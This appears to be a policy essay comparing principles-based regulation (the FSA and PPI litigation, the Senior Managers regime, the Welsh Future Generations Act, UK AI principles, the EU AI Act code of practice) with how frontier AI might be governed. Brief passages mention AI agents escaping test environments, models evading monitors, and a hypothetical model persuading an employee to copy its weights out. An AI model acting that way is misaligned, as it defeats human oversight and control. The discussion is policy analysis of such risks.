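The evidence on how managers interpret principles is thin. When Black wrote in 2008, there was no detailed research on how firms were carrying out the fairness programme, and she relied partly on anecdotes and on studies of how consultants had spread risk management in other fields. She also cites a PwC survey in which 30% of financial institutions said that a significant obstacle was their boards' failure to fully accept or understand the role of compliance. Over 40% said that their systems for managing operational risk, which includes legal and compliance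 risk, were much less developed than those for market or credit risk. These results suggest that many compliance departments were not equipped to exercise more judgement, but they don't show how any manager decided what a principle meant. To learn that, a researcher would have to follow one principle through several firms and observe who persuaded whom.

### The banks go to court

Payment protection insurance covers a borrower's loan repayments if, for example, the borrower becomes unable to work. British banks sold it widely and often badly. Customers could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides cases by what it considers "fair and reasonable". In the year to March 2009, it upheld 89% of complaints about this insurance.

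In August 2010 the FSA told firms how to handle complaints about past sales. It listed common failings and matched them to the Principles and rules they usually broke. One failing concerned customers who had paid for the whole policy at the start, many of whom did not know that they would not get a proportionate refund if they cancelled early. The detailed rules required the seller to provide a written summary of the policy and tell the customer that it was important to read it. The FSA now said that in a mainly spoken sale, giving important information only in writing was not enough.

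The British Bankers' Association asked the High Court to strike the measures down. The association was annoyed, according to Retail Banker International, that regulators were applying new, consumer-friendly rules to old sales. In court, however, the banks did not rely on the doctrine of "legitimate expectation", which can hold a public body such as the FSA to what it has led people to expect. Their lawyer, David Pannick, said the case was about the meaning of the statute.

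His first argument was that if customers could not sue over a breach of a Principle, they could not get compensation for it by complaining either. His second, more ambitious argument was that where the FSA had written specific rules to put a Principle into effect, it could not use the Principle to demand more of a firm that followed those rules. The banks also argued that the FSA should have used a special statutory procedure for widespread failures, which gave firms more safeguards.

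Ouseley dismissed the claim in April 2011. He held that the statute prevented only lawsuits. The ombudsman had to decide what was fair and reasonable, and would break that duty by ignoring the Principles. On the second argument, he called the Principles the "ever present substrata" beneath the specific rules. The rules apply the Principles to particular situations but do not replace them, so a firm can follow every rule and still break a Principle. The FSA pointed out that no specific rule forbade selling a policy to somebody who could never claim on it. Ouseley thought the banks' approach would leave such gaps and push the regulator towards writing a rule for everything.

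Ouseley also doubted that the FSA had changed its approach. The Principles had covered these sales since 2005, and the FSA's Handbook warned that they could require more than its other rules did. This is a good answer to the claim that the duty was new, but the banks still had some reason to feel misled about what it required. Their lawyers produced a 2006 decision in which the ombudsman service rejected a complaint about refunds because the documents had disclosed the term. They also produced later decisions that went against firms, including a firm whose policy summary followed an agreement on refunds between the industry and the FSA. Ouseley provisionally thought that if those firms had complied with the specific rules, the ombudsman had not given adequate reasons. Because the banks had not relied on legitimate expectation, he did not have to decide whether such decisions could treat a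 firm unfairly.

So a conversation with one authority may not protect a firm from action by another, and complying with every specific rule does not give a manager a complete defence. An AI developer under a similar law could run every required test and still be in breach if it ignored a danger the tests did not cover.

The banks decided not to appeal (*Customer satisfaction*, New Law Journal, 2011). People had made more than 1.5 million complaints about the insurance since 2005. InsureReinsure (2011) gave an estimate that full compliance with the FSA's measures would cost the industry £1.9 billion to £4.5 billion, mostly in compensation.

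### Did principles fail in 2008?

After the 2008 financial crisis, critics blamed principles for "light touch" regulation that trusted banks to behave responsibly. In 2009 the FSA began to call itself "outcomes-focused", although it still described itself as principles-based when it defended its insurance measures in 2010. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Adair Turner, its new chair, told Parliament that regulators had put too much faith in markets to correct themselves. He said they had checked that banks had proper procedures but left business decisions to managers. Politicians, meanwhile, had urged them to be even less intrusive.

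Black replies that the failure was largely one of supervision. The FSA was supposed to keep a "close and continuous" watch on the mortgage bank Northern Rock, which collapsed in 2007, but its monitoring was remote and occasional. The FSA was far more intrusive in its fairness programme, which it presented as a model of principles-based regulation, but it never extended that approach to the soundness of banks. Black suggests the FSA was arguably not principles-based enough. Detailed rules did not work particularly well in the crisis either.

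This is a fair defence of principles as a form of law, but it makes the approach hard to refute. If the definition includes close supervision, any failure of supervision shows that the regulator was not really using the approach. A legislator needs to know whether a regulator can keep up close supervision when companies and politicians want less of it. Black's explanation of the FSA's double standard gives reason to doubt that it can. Retail customers are voters and retail firms could not easily move abroad, whereas large banks could take their wholesale business elsewhere, and London was competing for it with New York.

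The FSA became stricter after the crisis. It increased its supervisory staff by 30% and began to interview candidates for senior jobs at financial firms. Between October 2008 and January 2010 it held 332 interviews and rejected 25 candidates. It also announced fines of up to 40% of an individual's pay from the relevant job, which could be far larger than Briant's £14,000.

### The Senior Managers regime

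A firm can break a principle without any one person being clearly responsible. A 2013 report, *Changing Banking for Good*, criticised the system then used to approve people for important jobs. In 2016 Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks, and later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators that replaced the FSA in 2013 now run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) deals with how firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) with the soundness of banks and insurers.

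The regime has three parts. A regulator must approve most senior managers before they start, firms must certify every year that certain less senior staff are fit for their jobs, and almost all staff must follow basic conduct rules. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map showing how these fit together, so a supervisor can look for gaps.

Under the "duty of responsibility", a regulator can penalise a senior manager if three conditions are met:

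1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened.
3. She did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

The regulator has to prove all three. The third condition, the "reasonable steps" test, protects a manager who did her job properly but was unlucky. Suppose a bank's head of lending is responsible for sales, and branches mislead customers for a year. She would probably have a good defence if she had checked the sales figures, investigated odd results and asked the board for more staff, but probably not if she had delegated the work to a deputy and never asked about it again. The test is itself a principle, so managers have to learn what it requires, much as they learned about fairness. The conduct rules apply similar tests to narrower duties. Travers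 Smith's *Reform Of The SMCR* (2026) warns that a senior manager could break these rules by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that staff report matters the FCA needs to know about.

Ten years after the regime began, regulators had brought no cases under the duty of responsibility, according to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, a legal briefing from 2026. It adds that action against individuals by other routes has not noticeably risen either, at least in the public's perception. The lack of cases could mean that managers now take enough care or that the third condition is too hard to prove, but we can't tell which from the number of cases alone.

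The same briefing says that people generally see the regime as a good way to define responsibilities and improve governance. The PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) found widespread support for simplifying the regime without losing its benefits. These judgements come largely from the industry, which knows the regime best but also bears its costs. They are weaker evidence than a comparison of how firms behaved before and after 2016.

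The government wants to halve the burden on firms. A first set of reforms took effect from April 2026 and included giving firms up to six months to report changes to statements of responsibilities. National Law Review's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026) reports that the Treasury also plans to remove the requirements for these statements from legislation, which would give the regulators more discretion.

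In October 2026 the regulators proposed to abolish annual certification and to let firms fill more of their senior posts by notifying the regulators instead of seeking approval. Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) estimates that the changes would save about £2 billion over ten years and cut applications to the PRA for approval by around 43%. PRA-regulated firms would still need approval for their chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs. The consultation closes in January 2027, and the regulators hope to publish final rules by the end of June.

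The posts that would move to notification include the head of internal audit and the chair of the board's risk committee, according to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026). Relaxing the checks on these posts is surprising, because the people who hold them are supposed to challenge the rest of management. The regulators say they would not tolerate weaker candidates, though they accept that a lighter regime may bring more risk. The FCA would also abolish a catch-all role, which it considers overused, for responsibilities that belong to no other senior manager. Firms would have to reassign those responsibilities carefully to avoid leaving some without an owner.

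### Could this work at an AI company?

A legislature could require frontier developers to name responsible managers in the same way. At the company whose research and security teams each assumed that the other looked after the stop button, a statement of responsibilities would give the job to one executive. A supervisor would then know whom to question, and the executive would have a personal reason to ask whether the rehearsals were realistic and to keep a record of what she told the board.

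For frontier AI, it would be harder to judge which steps were reasonable. A supervisor can compare a bank's sales checks with those of many other banks, and the FSA used such comparisons to teach firms what fairness meant. But there are only a few frontier developers, and if all of them neglect the same danger, a manager can truthfully say that she did what others in her position do.

British regulators also learned from a large number of complaints about payment protection insurance which products and sales methods were causing harm. The FSA could then correct its reading of the Principles and make banks compensate customers for past sales. Even so, more than five years passed between 2005, when the FSA began regulating these sales, and the judgment. Regulators will not receive large numbers of complaints about loss of control over AI while there is still time to change the rules, and compensation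 afterwards might be impossible.

Britain's financial supervisors were experienced, but they still missed the trouble at Northern Rock. Schuett and colleagues assume that AI regulators start with less expertise and information. Northern Rock is probably a closer parallel to long-term AI risk than the insurance scandal is, because the harm was rare and very large, few customers could have seen it coming, and politicians were afraid of driving business abroad.

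An AI regulator could partly make up for the lack of complaints by collecting reports of near misses. It could require developers to report every failed shutdown rehearsal and every test in which a model evaded its monitors, and require the named manager to explain what she did about each. The regulator could then publish examples of good and poor responses, as the FSA did for fairness, so that managers could compare their own conduct with something more specific than "reasonable steps".

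## Duties to "have regard" to a principle: Wales and the United Kingdom's AI principles

British financial regulators can penalise a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Parliament often gives public bodies a much lighter duty to "have regard" to a principle when they make decisions. They must consider the principle but may then decide against it. This is about the weakest way to make a principle binding, and legislators can easily agree on it because it doesn't require a particular result.

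Suppose an energy regulator must decide whether a grid company may let an AI agent switch power lines without human approval, and the principle is that AI should stay under human control. If the regulator only has to have regard to the principle, it must consider how staff would override the agent, but it can still approve the plan because the plan will save money. If it must take all reasonable steps to preserve human control, it would probably have to insist on an override that was cheap to install. If it must ensure human control, approval would be unlawful whenever staff could not override the agent, however carefully the regulator had considered the matter.

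Many statutes require "due" regard. In 2008, in a planning case brought by Irish Travellers, the Court of Appeal held that a duty to have due regard to the need for racial equality required the decision-maker to give equality the attention appropriate in the circumstances, not to achieve it. The decision-maker could then weigh equality against other considerations.

A careless public body can still breach such a duty. In 2020 the same court ruled against South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition cameras. The Equality Act 2010 requires the police to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, but the force had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, and the manufacturer would not reveal the training data. Nobody proved that the software was biased, but the force lost on this point because it had not taken reasonable steps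 to find out. The duty led to scientists testing the software, after which the force resumed using such cameras.

### The Welsh Act

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires Welsh public bodies, including ministers, councils and health boards, to act in a way that seeks to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The Act has seven goals: a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities and a vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* emphasises that a body must work towards all seven. The goals can conflict, though, since a new factory might make a town more prosperous but its river less resilient.

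Each body sets and publishes its own objectives, which it must design to contribute as much as possible to the goals, and then takes all reasonable steps to meet them. In doing so it must take account of five "ways of working":

- Long term: it balances present needs against the ability to meet future ones.
- Prevention: it acts to stop problems from arising or getting worse.
- Integration: it considers how its objectives affect the goals, its other objectives and those of other bodies.
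- Collaboration: it works with others who could help.
- Involvement: it involves people with an interest in the goals, and tries to reflect the diversity of the population.

The Act therefore combines a duty to consider with a stronger duty to take reasonable steps, but the stronger duty applies to objectives that the body has written for itself.

The Commissioner advises public bodies, monitors their progress and can review how well a body is safeguarding future generations. If the Commissioner makes a recommendation after a review, the body must take all reasonable steps to follow it, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way of achieving the same aim. It must also publish its response. The Commissioner cannot fine anyone or overturn a decision. The Auditor General for Wales examines every body at least once between elections to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, to see whether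 the body followed the five ways of working when it set its objectives and acted on them.

### A motorway and three reviews

The best-known decision associated with the Act is the cancellation of the M4 relief road, a 14-mile motorway planned south of Newport across protected wetlands. Sophie Howe, then the Commissioner, opposed it, and other opponents also relied on the Act. The Welsh Government's lawyers told the public inquiry that the road was compatible with the Act, and the inspector recommended building it. In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road. He said the government could not afford it, and that he would have rejected it even if it could, because he gave more weight than the inspector did to the environmental damage.

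The Act gave the road's opponents an official ally and language for making their case, and it may well have made refusal easier to defend. It didn't determine the result, since the inspector and the minister worked under the same Act and disagreed. Nobody can say whether Drakeford would have approved a cheaper road if the Act hadn't existed.

Official reviews have been lukewarm. In 2020 the Auditor General found that public bodies could show they were applying the Act, but had to apply it much better to make a real difference. In 2021 a Senedd committee complained that short-term funding made it hard for public bodies to plan ahead. In 2025 the Auditor General concluded that the Act was not driving the intended system-wide change. These reviews mostly examined how bodies planned and worked. They give little evidence on whether people in Wales are better off than they would have been without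 the Act. Its effect on people who will live there in 2080 would be very hard to measure.

### Can anyone sue?

A claimant argued that Neath Port Talbot council breached the Act by deciding to close Cymer Afan Comprehensive School. According to 11KBW (2019), the chambers of the council's barristers, the council replied that the Act imposed only general duties, which gave an individual no right to judicial review (a court's examination of whether a public body acted lawfully). The council also said it had complied with those duties.

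In March 2019 Mrs Justice Lambert refused permission for a full hearing. According to BBC News' *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'*, she did not think it arguable that the Act did more than set a "high-level target duty", which was "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and applied to a class of people instead of individuals. Judicial review was therefore the wrong way to enforce it. She also found the closure "not inconsistent" with the council's published objectives. Another judge might feel free to reconsider whether the duty can be enforced through judicial review, because the claim would have failed on the second ground anyway and the case ended at the permission stage.

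A duty is justiciable if a court can decide whether somebody has broken it and order a suitable remedy. The judge needs a standard she can apply without making the policy herself. She can decide as a question of fact whether a council assessed how closing a school would affect bus journeys, but whether the closure makes Wales "more resilient" depends on how one values village schools and council budgets, among other things. A duty is also easier to enforce in court if it applies to a particular decision, because the court can then cancel that decision and tell the public body to take it again. A target duty requires a body to aim at something for the population as a whole, so falling short in one case does not break it.

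The same council lost a case about schools three years later, when a group promoting Welsh-language education challenged its plan for a new English-medium "super school". The council had to assess how the plan would affect the Welsh language, and the High Court quashed the plan because the council had not properly considered the effect on nearby Welsh-medium schools. Landmark Chambers' *High Court quashes plan for new super school* quotes a passage explaining that a "real possibility" of an effect is enough to require an assessment, even if the effect is not certain or very likely. The High Court's *R (RhAG) v. Neath Port Talbot CBC* (2022) mentions the 2015 Act as part of the legal background, but the claimants won on the narrower duty to assess.

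Welsh courts also hear claims about broader duties to consider. In 2026 a pupil argued that Carmarthenshire council had not properly considered its "socio-economic duty", which requires Welsh public bodies to have due regard to reducing inequality when they take strategic decisions. The judge examined the argument and rejected it (Solicitors Journal's *ST v Carmarthenshire County Council*). In another case that summer, a judge told the same council to give "conscientious consideration" to alternatives to closing a school with 32 pupils, though he did not halt the process (Nation.Cymru's *Judge warns council over plans to close rural Welsh-language school*). Courts can therefore rule on whether a body has met a duty to consider. The Welsh Act is harder for them to apply because its goals are broad and far removed from any single decision.

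The campaigners' barrister in the Cymer Afan case thought the judgment showed that the Act was useless. The Act's defenders can reply that it was meant to work through planning and reporting. Law Wales' *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* describes the Act as a framework under which authorities "seek to achieve" the goals and show how they are working towards them. An auditor can examine how an authority plans over several years, which a judge looking at one school closure cannot do. Some of the Act's duties are also quite definite. If a council published no objectives, a court could probably order it to publish some.

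This reply is reasonable, but it depends heavily on whether anyone minds a bad report. A chief executive short of money will probably deal first with the duties a court can enforce, and the Auditor General's findings suggest many have done so.

### Five AI principles without a statute

In March 2023 the British government published five principles for AI: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people should be able to challenge harmful decisions. Existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, were to apply the principles in their own fields, so the medicines regulator would decide what safety meant for a diagnostic tool, and the financial regulators would decide what fairness meant for a lending model.

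The principles had no statutory force. The government expected to add a duty on regulators to have due regard to them once parliamentary time allowed, which it thought would strengthen the regulators' mandate while leaving them room for judgement. But it wanted to see first whether regulators would apply the principles voluntarily, and it feared that rigid legislation would hold back innovation. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* gives flexibility and agility as the other reasons for waiting. In February 2024 the government deferred the duty again and asked leading regulators to publish their plans for AI instead, and it lost office that July.

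The duty would have placed little burden on regulators, although waiting was defensible while nobody knew how they would respond to the principles. Many regulators already have a statutory duty to have regard to economic growth. A regulator that must by law consider growth, but is only encouraged to consider AI safety, has a reason to put growth first. In 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, questioned three regulators about how they balanced the two.

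A statutory duty would not have given regulators more staff or new powers. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and witnesses told the committee that a lack of resources was the main obstacle to regulating it (Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*). An earlier Commons committee had also asked the government to identify gaps in regulators' powers, according to the law firm Wiggin.

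### No bill by December 2026

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised something stronger than a duty to have regard, saying it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* reports that people expected a draft bill at the end of 2024 and later a consultation, but neither had appeared by spring 2026. In January 2026 a peer asked for a timetable for legislation on superintelligence. The minister, Lord Leong, answered that existing regulators would apply "cross-cutting principles such as safety, fairness and transparency" (Hansard (2026)), which was essentially the 2023 policy. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) noted that the government's legislative programme of May 2026 also contained no AI bill.

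Pressure grew after Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, partly because AI agents had broken out of their developers' test environments and attacked real companies. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as an AI system capable of seriously damaging British security. That capability would have to be predicted before the system existed, so the bill would let the government monitor and restrict "precursors". More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills of this kind rarely pass without government support.

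Two parliamentary committees then asked for ordinary regulation. In September the human rights committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The government committed to neither and said it would keep the existing framework under review (Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of any power to inspect a model, require incident reports or stop a release. It proposed a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

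Unlike the duty deferred in 2023, that duty would fall on the companies that build the models, and it would cover outcomes as well as what the companies considered. As Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the government's AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator could pause training or prohibit deployment. The committee wants the bill in the next parliamentary session.

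The government has moved more cautiously. In October the AI minister said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) that the government was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, could deal with loss of control over AI, perhaps through reports of near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that the announcement contained "no obligation on AI developers". She added in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that any reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims.

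On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must remain in control of AI. He proposed four principles for international agreement: control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises new standards from the AI Security Institute and another £500 million for model testing and cyber defence, but no AI bill. In early December 2026, British regulators still had no general statutory duty to consider the 2023 principles, and no British statute dealt specifically with frontier developers.

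### What "regard" could do about long-term risk

Burnham's principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". If Parliament turned it into a duty to have regard, a regulator could consider human control and then lawfully let something else outweigh it, despite the word "always". A judge would check that the regulator had really considered the matter, but would not normally decide whether a 1% chance of losing control was too high.

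The duty would also not cover the most important decisions. Regulators can have regard to a principle only when exercising a power, and no British regulator has the power to approve the training or release of a frontier model. The AI Security Institute tests such models before release, but it isn't a regulator and depends on the developers' cooperation. Most of those developers are in the United States or China. A company's decision to start a training run is also not normally open to judicial review.

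Even when a regulator has a decision to make, it can only consider what it knows. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). If a court finds a breach, it usually orders the public body to decide again, which would achieve little if a dangerous model's weights were already public.

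Public bodies do, however, make many of their own decisions about AI, such as buying agents, connecting them to government databases and allowing them into hospitals and power grids. After the facial recognition case, a department with a duty to have due regard to human control could not safely rely on a supplier's assurance that its agent always obeys a stop command. The department would need to test the agent or find someone independent who had tested it, and a claimant could ask to see the results.

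Parliament could also borrow the planning half of the Welsh Act. Narayan's department is working out how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. A statute could require ministers to publish objectives for that work, such as how quickly they should be able to disconnect a rogue agent from public systems, and require the National Audit Office to examine whether ministers had met them. If an exercise showed that they had not, the auditor could report the failure before an accident happened.

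## The EU AI Act: a broad duty given detail by a code of practice

The European Union already has the kind of statute the British committees are asking for, one that puts duties directly on the companies that build frontier models. Article 55 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers any company, including American and Chinese ones, that places a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" on the EU market. A systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the many products that use them. It also has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

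The company has four duties:

- to test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would
- to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level"
- to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- to keep the model and the hardware that runs it adequately secure

Article 55 gives very little detail on how to do any of this. It requires standardised test protocols, though few existed in 2024. It doesn't list the dangers to look for, set an acceptable level of risk or specify who in the company should decide. Two engineers could therefore cite the article in support of opposite conclusions about whether a model was ready for release.

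The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Engineers often estimate this number by multiplying six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU threshold but far below California's 10^26. The developer must notify the European Commission but may argue that the model isn't advanced enough to pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

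The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €50 billion could therefore pay up to €1.5 billion.

### Drafting the code

The Act left most of the detail to a code of practice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, and almost 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and national governments took part. The chairs for safety and security were the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, had co-written *From Principles to Rules*, which recommends that legislators begin with broad principles.

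The chairs published three drafts before the final text. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited written comments from participants and observers by 15 January 2025. Two months later, *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) announced another survey and workshops for providers. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, complained that such workshops gave the companies more direct access to the drafters than anyone else had.

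The code became shorter and somewhat less prescriptive during drafting. The second draft had performance indicators as well as commitments and measures, but the final version has no indicators. The third draft had sixteen commitments on safety and security, which the chairs reduced to ten.

The most heated argument with civil society was over which risks companies must always assess. The first draft's list included both large-scale discrimination and loss of control. By the third draft, discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights had moved to a list of risks that companies only had to consider, and rights groups objected. The final code partly reversed this change by requiring companies to look for risks to fundamental rights, though they can still decide that a particular model poses none that is systemic. They cannot decide this about loss of control, which stayed on the compulsory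 list throughout.

The companies' main complaint was that the code went too far. Meta refused to sign, saying it created legal uncertainty and included measures well beyond the scope of the Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow down AI in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

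### From framework to release

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) came out in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

Under the first commitment, a company writes a safety framework that describes when it will test a model, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it will add as risks grow. The framework also estimates when the company's models will reach the next level of risk. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if, for example, a near miss suggests that its models have become too dangerous. Companies that made the Seoul pledges agreed to write a similar document,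 but the pledges gave no regulator the right to read the full version.

The second commitment is to identify systemic risks. Signatories must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks and write scenarios showing how each risk could happen.

The company must then analyse each risk. It collects outside evidence, tests the model, works out the steps that could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can give the estimate in words, such as "unlikely" probability and "high" impact. Wasil and colleagues, who wanted the regulator to set limits like 1 in 100,000, would probably find this far too loose.

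The requirements for tests are stricter. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, and at least match the skill of the people who might misuse it. They need access to a version with the fewest safeguards, and the code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the company has already assessed, or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty.

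An independent evaluator must not depend financially on the developer, but the code does not specify who pays the evaluator. A large testing firm with many clients could presumably charge the developer and still count as independent, but a small firm that got most of its income from that developer could not.

Under the fourth commitment, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must define measurable "tiers" of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. It then adds a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. If the risks are unacceptable, it must stop developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced them. Anthropic, which remains a signatory of the code, dropped a similar promise from its own policy in February 2026. As in Seoul, however, each company sets its own tiers and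 must justify them.

The next two commitments concern safeguards. The company chooses safety measures that suit the model, such as filtering its training data, monitoring its outputs or giving access only to vetted users. It must also protect the model's weights against theft. At a minimum, the code requires protection against a group about as capable as ten experienced hackers, working for several months with up to €1 million and no prior access to the company. Companies must also guard against insiders and any other attackers they expect. A foreign intelligence service could have a thousand times that budget, so the level of security required depends heavily on whether the company says it expects one.

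Under the seventh commitment, the company explains its decision in a model report. The report must give detailed reasons why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must also include the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples from each test, and explain how outside evaluators influenced the decision. Random examples make it harder for a company to show the regulator only its model's best behaviour, although five are unlikely to reveal misbehaviour that occurs once in a thousand attempts. The company updates the report every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed or it is about to release a replacement.

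The report is due by the day of release, but a company acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report immediately. The AI Office therefore doesn't license models, and a company can release one before any official has read the company's explanation of why it should be safe.

### Responsibility inside the company

The eighth commitment is to define responsibilities "across all levels of the organisation". It applies to the company's management body, the board or similar organ that directs the company and oversees its executives. A company can satisfy the requirement by allocating four jobs as follows:

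| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board, such as a risk committee, or another independent body |
| Managing the risk itself | Executives who run the activities that create it, such as the head of research |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer |
| Checking whether it is adequate | The head of internal audit or someone similar, with outside help where appropriate |

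The executive in the third row "must not also be responsible for the Signatory's core business activities" that may create systemic risk. A head of product whose bonus depends on an early launch should not be the only person assessing whether the launch is safe. The board must also check whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because safety researchers often need the same scarce chips as the teams building the next model.

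A company may organise itself differently if it can show that its arrangement suits its structure. The code does not give the chief risk officer a veto over a release, and it creates nothing like the British duty of responsibility for individual senior managers. The Commission fines the company, although company law may let shareholders sue a director whose neglect led to a fine.

The same commitment requires a "healthy risk culture". Possible signs are anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report dangers to the authorities. An auditor can collect such surveys much more easily than she can tell whether the leadership listens to those concerns.

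### Reporting what went wrong

Under the ninth commitment, a company must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadline for a first report runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage
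- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

A company has to report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Near misses have no separate deadline, but the company may have to revise its framework and model report because of one.

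The last commitment requires companies to keep detailed records. They must also publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, but they can leave out commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

### Reading the commitments by their purpose

Samwald and colleagues expected developers to encounter situations the code did not cover. Signatories therefore recognise that they must interpret every commitment in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The code calls this "purposive interpretation" particularly important because AI changes so quickly.

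Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model can copy its weights to an outside server. In a test, a model fails to copy them itself but persuades an employee to do it. The model has not reached the threshold on a literal reading, because it copied nothing itself, but it has on a purposive reading, because the threshold is meant to detect models that can get out of the company's control.

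This is close to how Ouseley read the British Principles, and closer to Dworkin's view of interpretation than to the conversational one, because a manager who notices a new danger cannot wait for the AI Office to mention it before acting.

European courts routinely consider a law's purpose, so the instruction would hardly surprise an EU judge, but it makes compliance less predictable. A company's lawyers could also cite purpose to argue that the company may skip a required test because another method reduces the risk better. The code partly invites this argument by encouraging alternatives that are at least as safe and more efficient. A voluntary code cannot widen the Act itself, however generously someone reads it.

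### What a signature is worth

Signing the code is optional, but Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, has to find another adequate method and convince the Commission that it works. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests comparing that method with the code point by point, and warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information.

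In the drafters' view, following the code is "not conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office could accept that a company followed the whole code and still find a breach of Article 55. The code's status is therefore much like that of the industry guidance that the British FSA confirmed. Official European standards will give companies firmer protection once they exist, because they carry a legal presumption of compliance. Until then, the main benefits of signing the code are a familiar checklist and possibly a smaller fine, since the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets one.

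### Loss of control, followed to a company's policy

Article 55 doesn't mention loss of control. The Act's closest reference is in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Judges can use a recital to help interpret a duty, but not to create one.

The code supplies the missing definition of loss of control, which is the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A stop button alone is therefore not enough, because people must also be able to steer and change the model. The definition does not require a person to approve each action.

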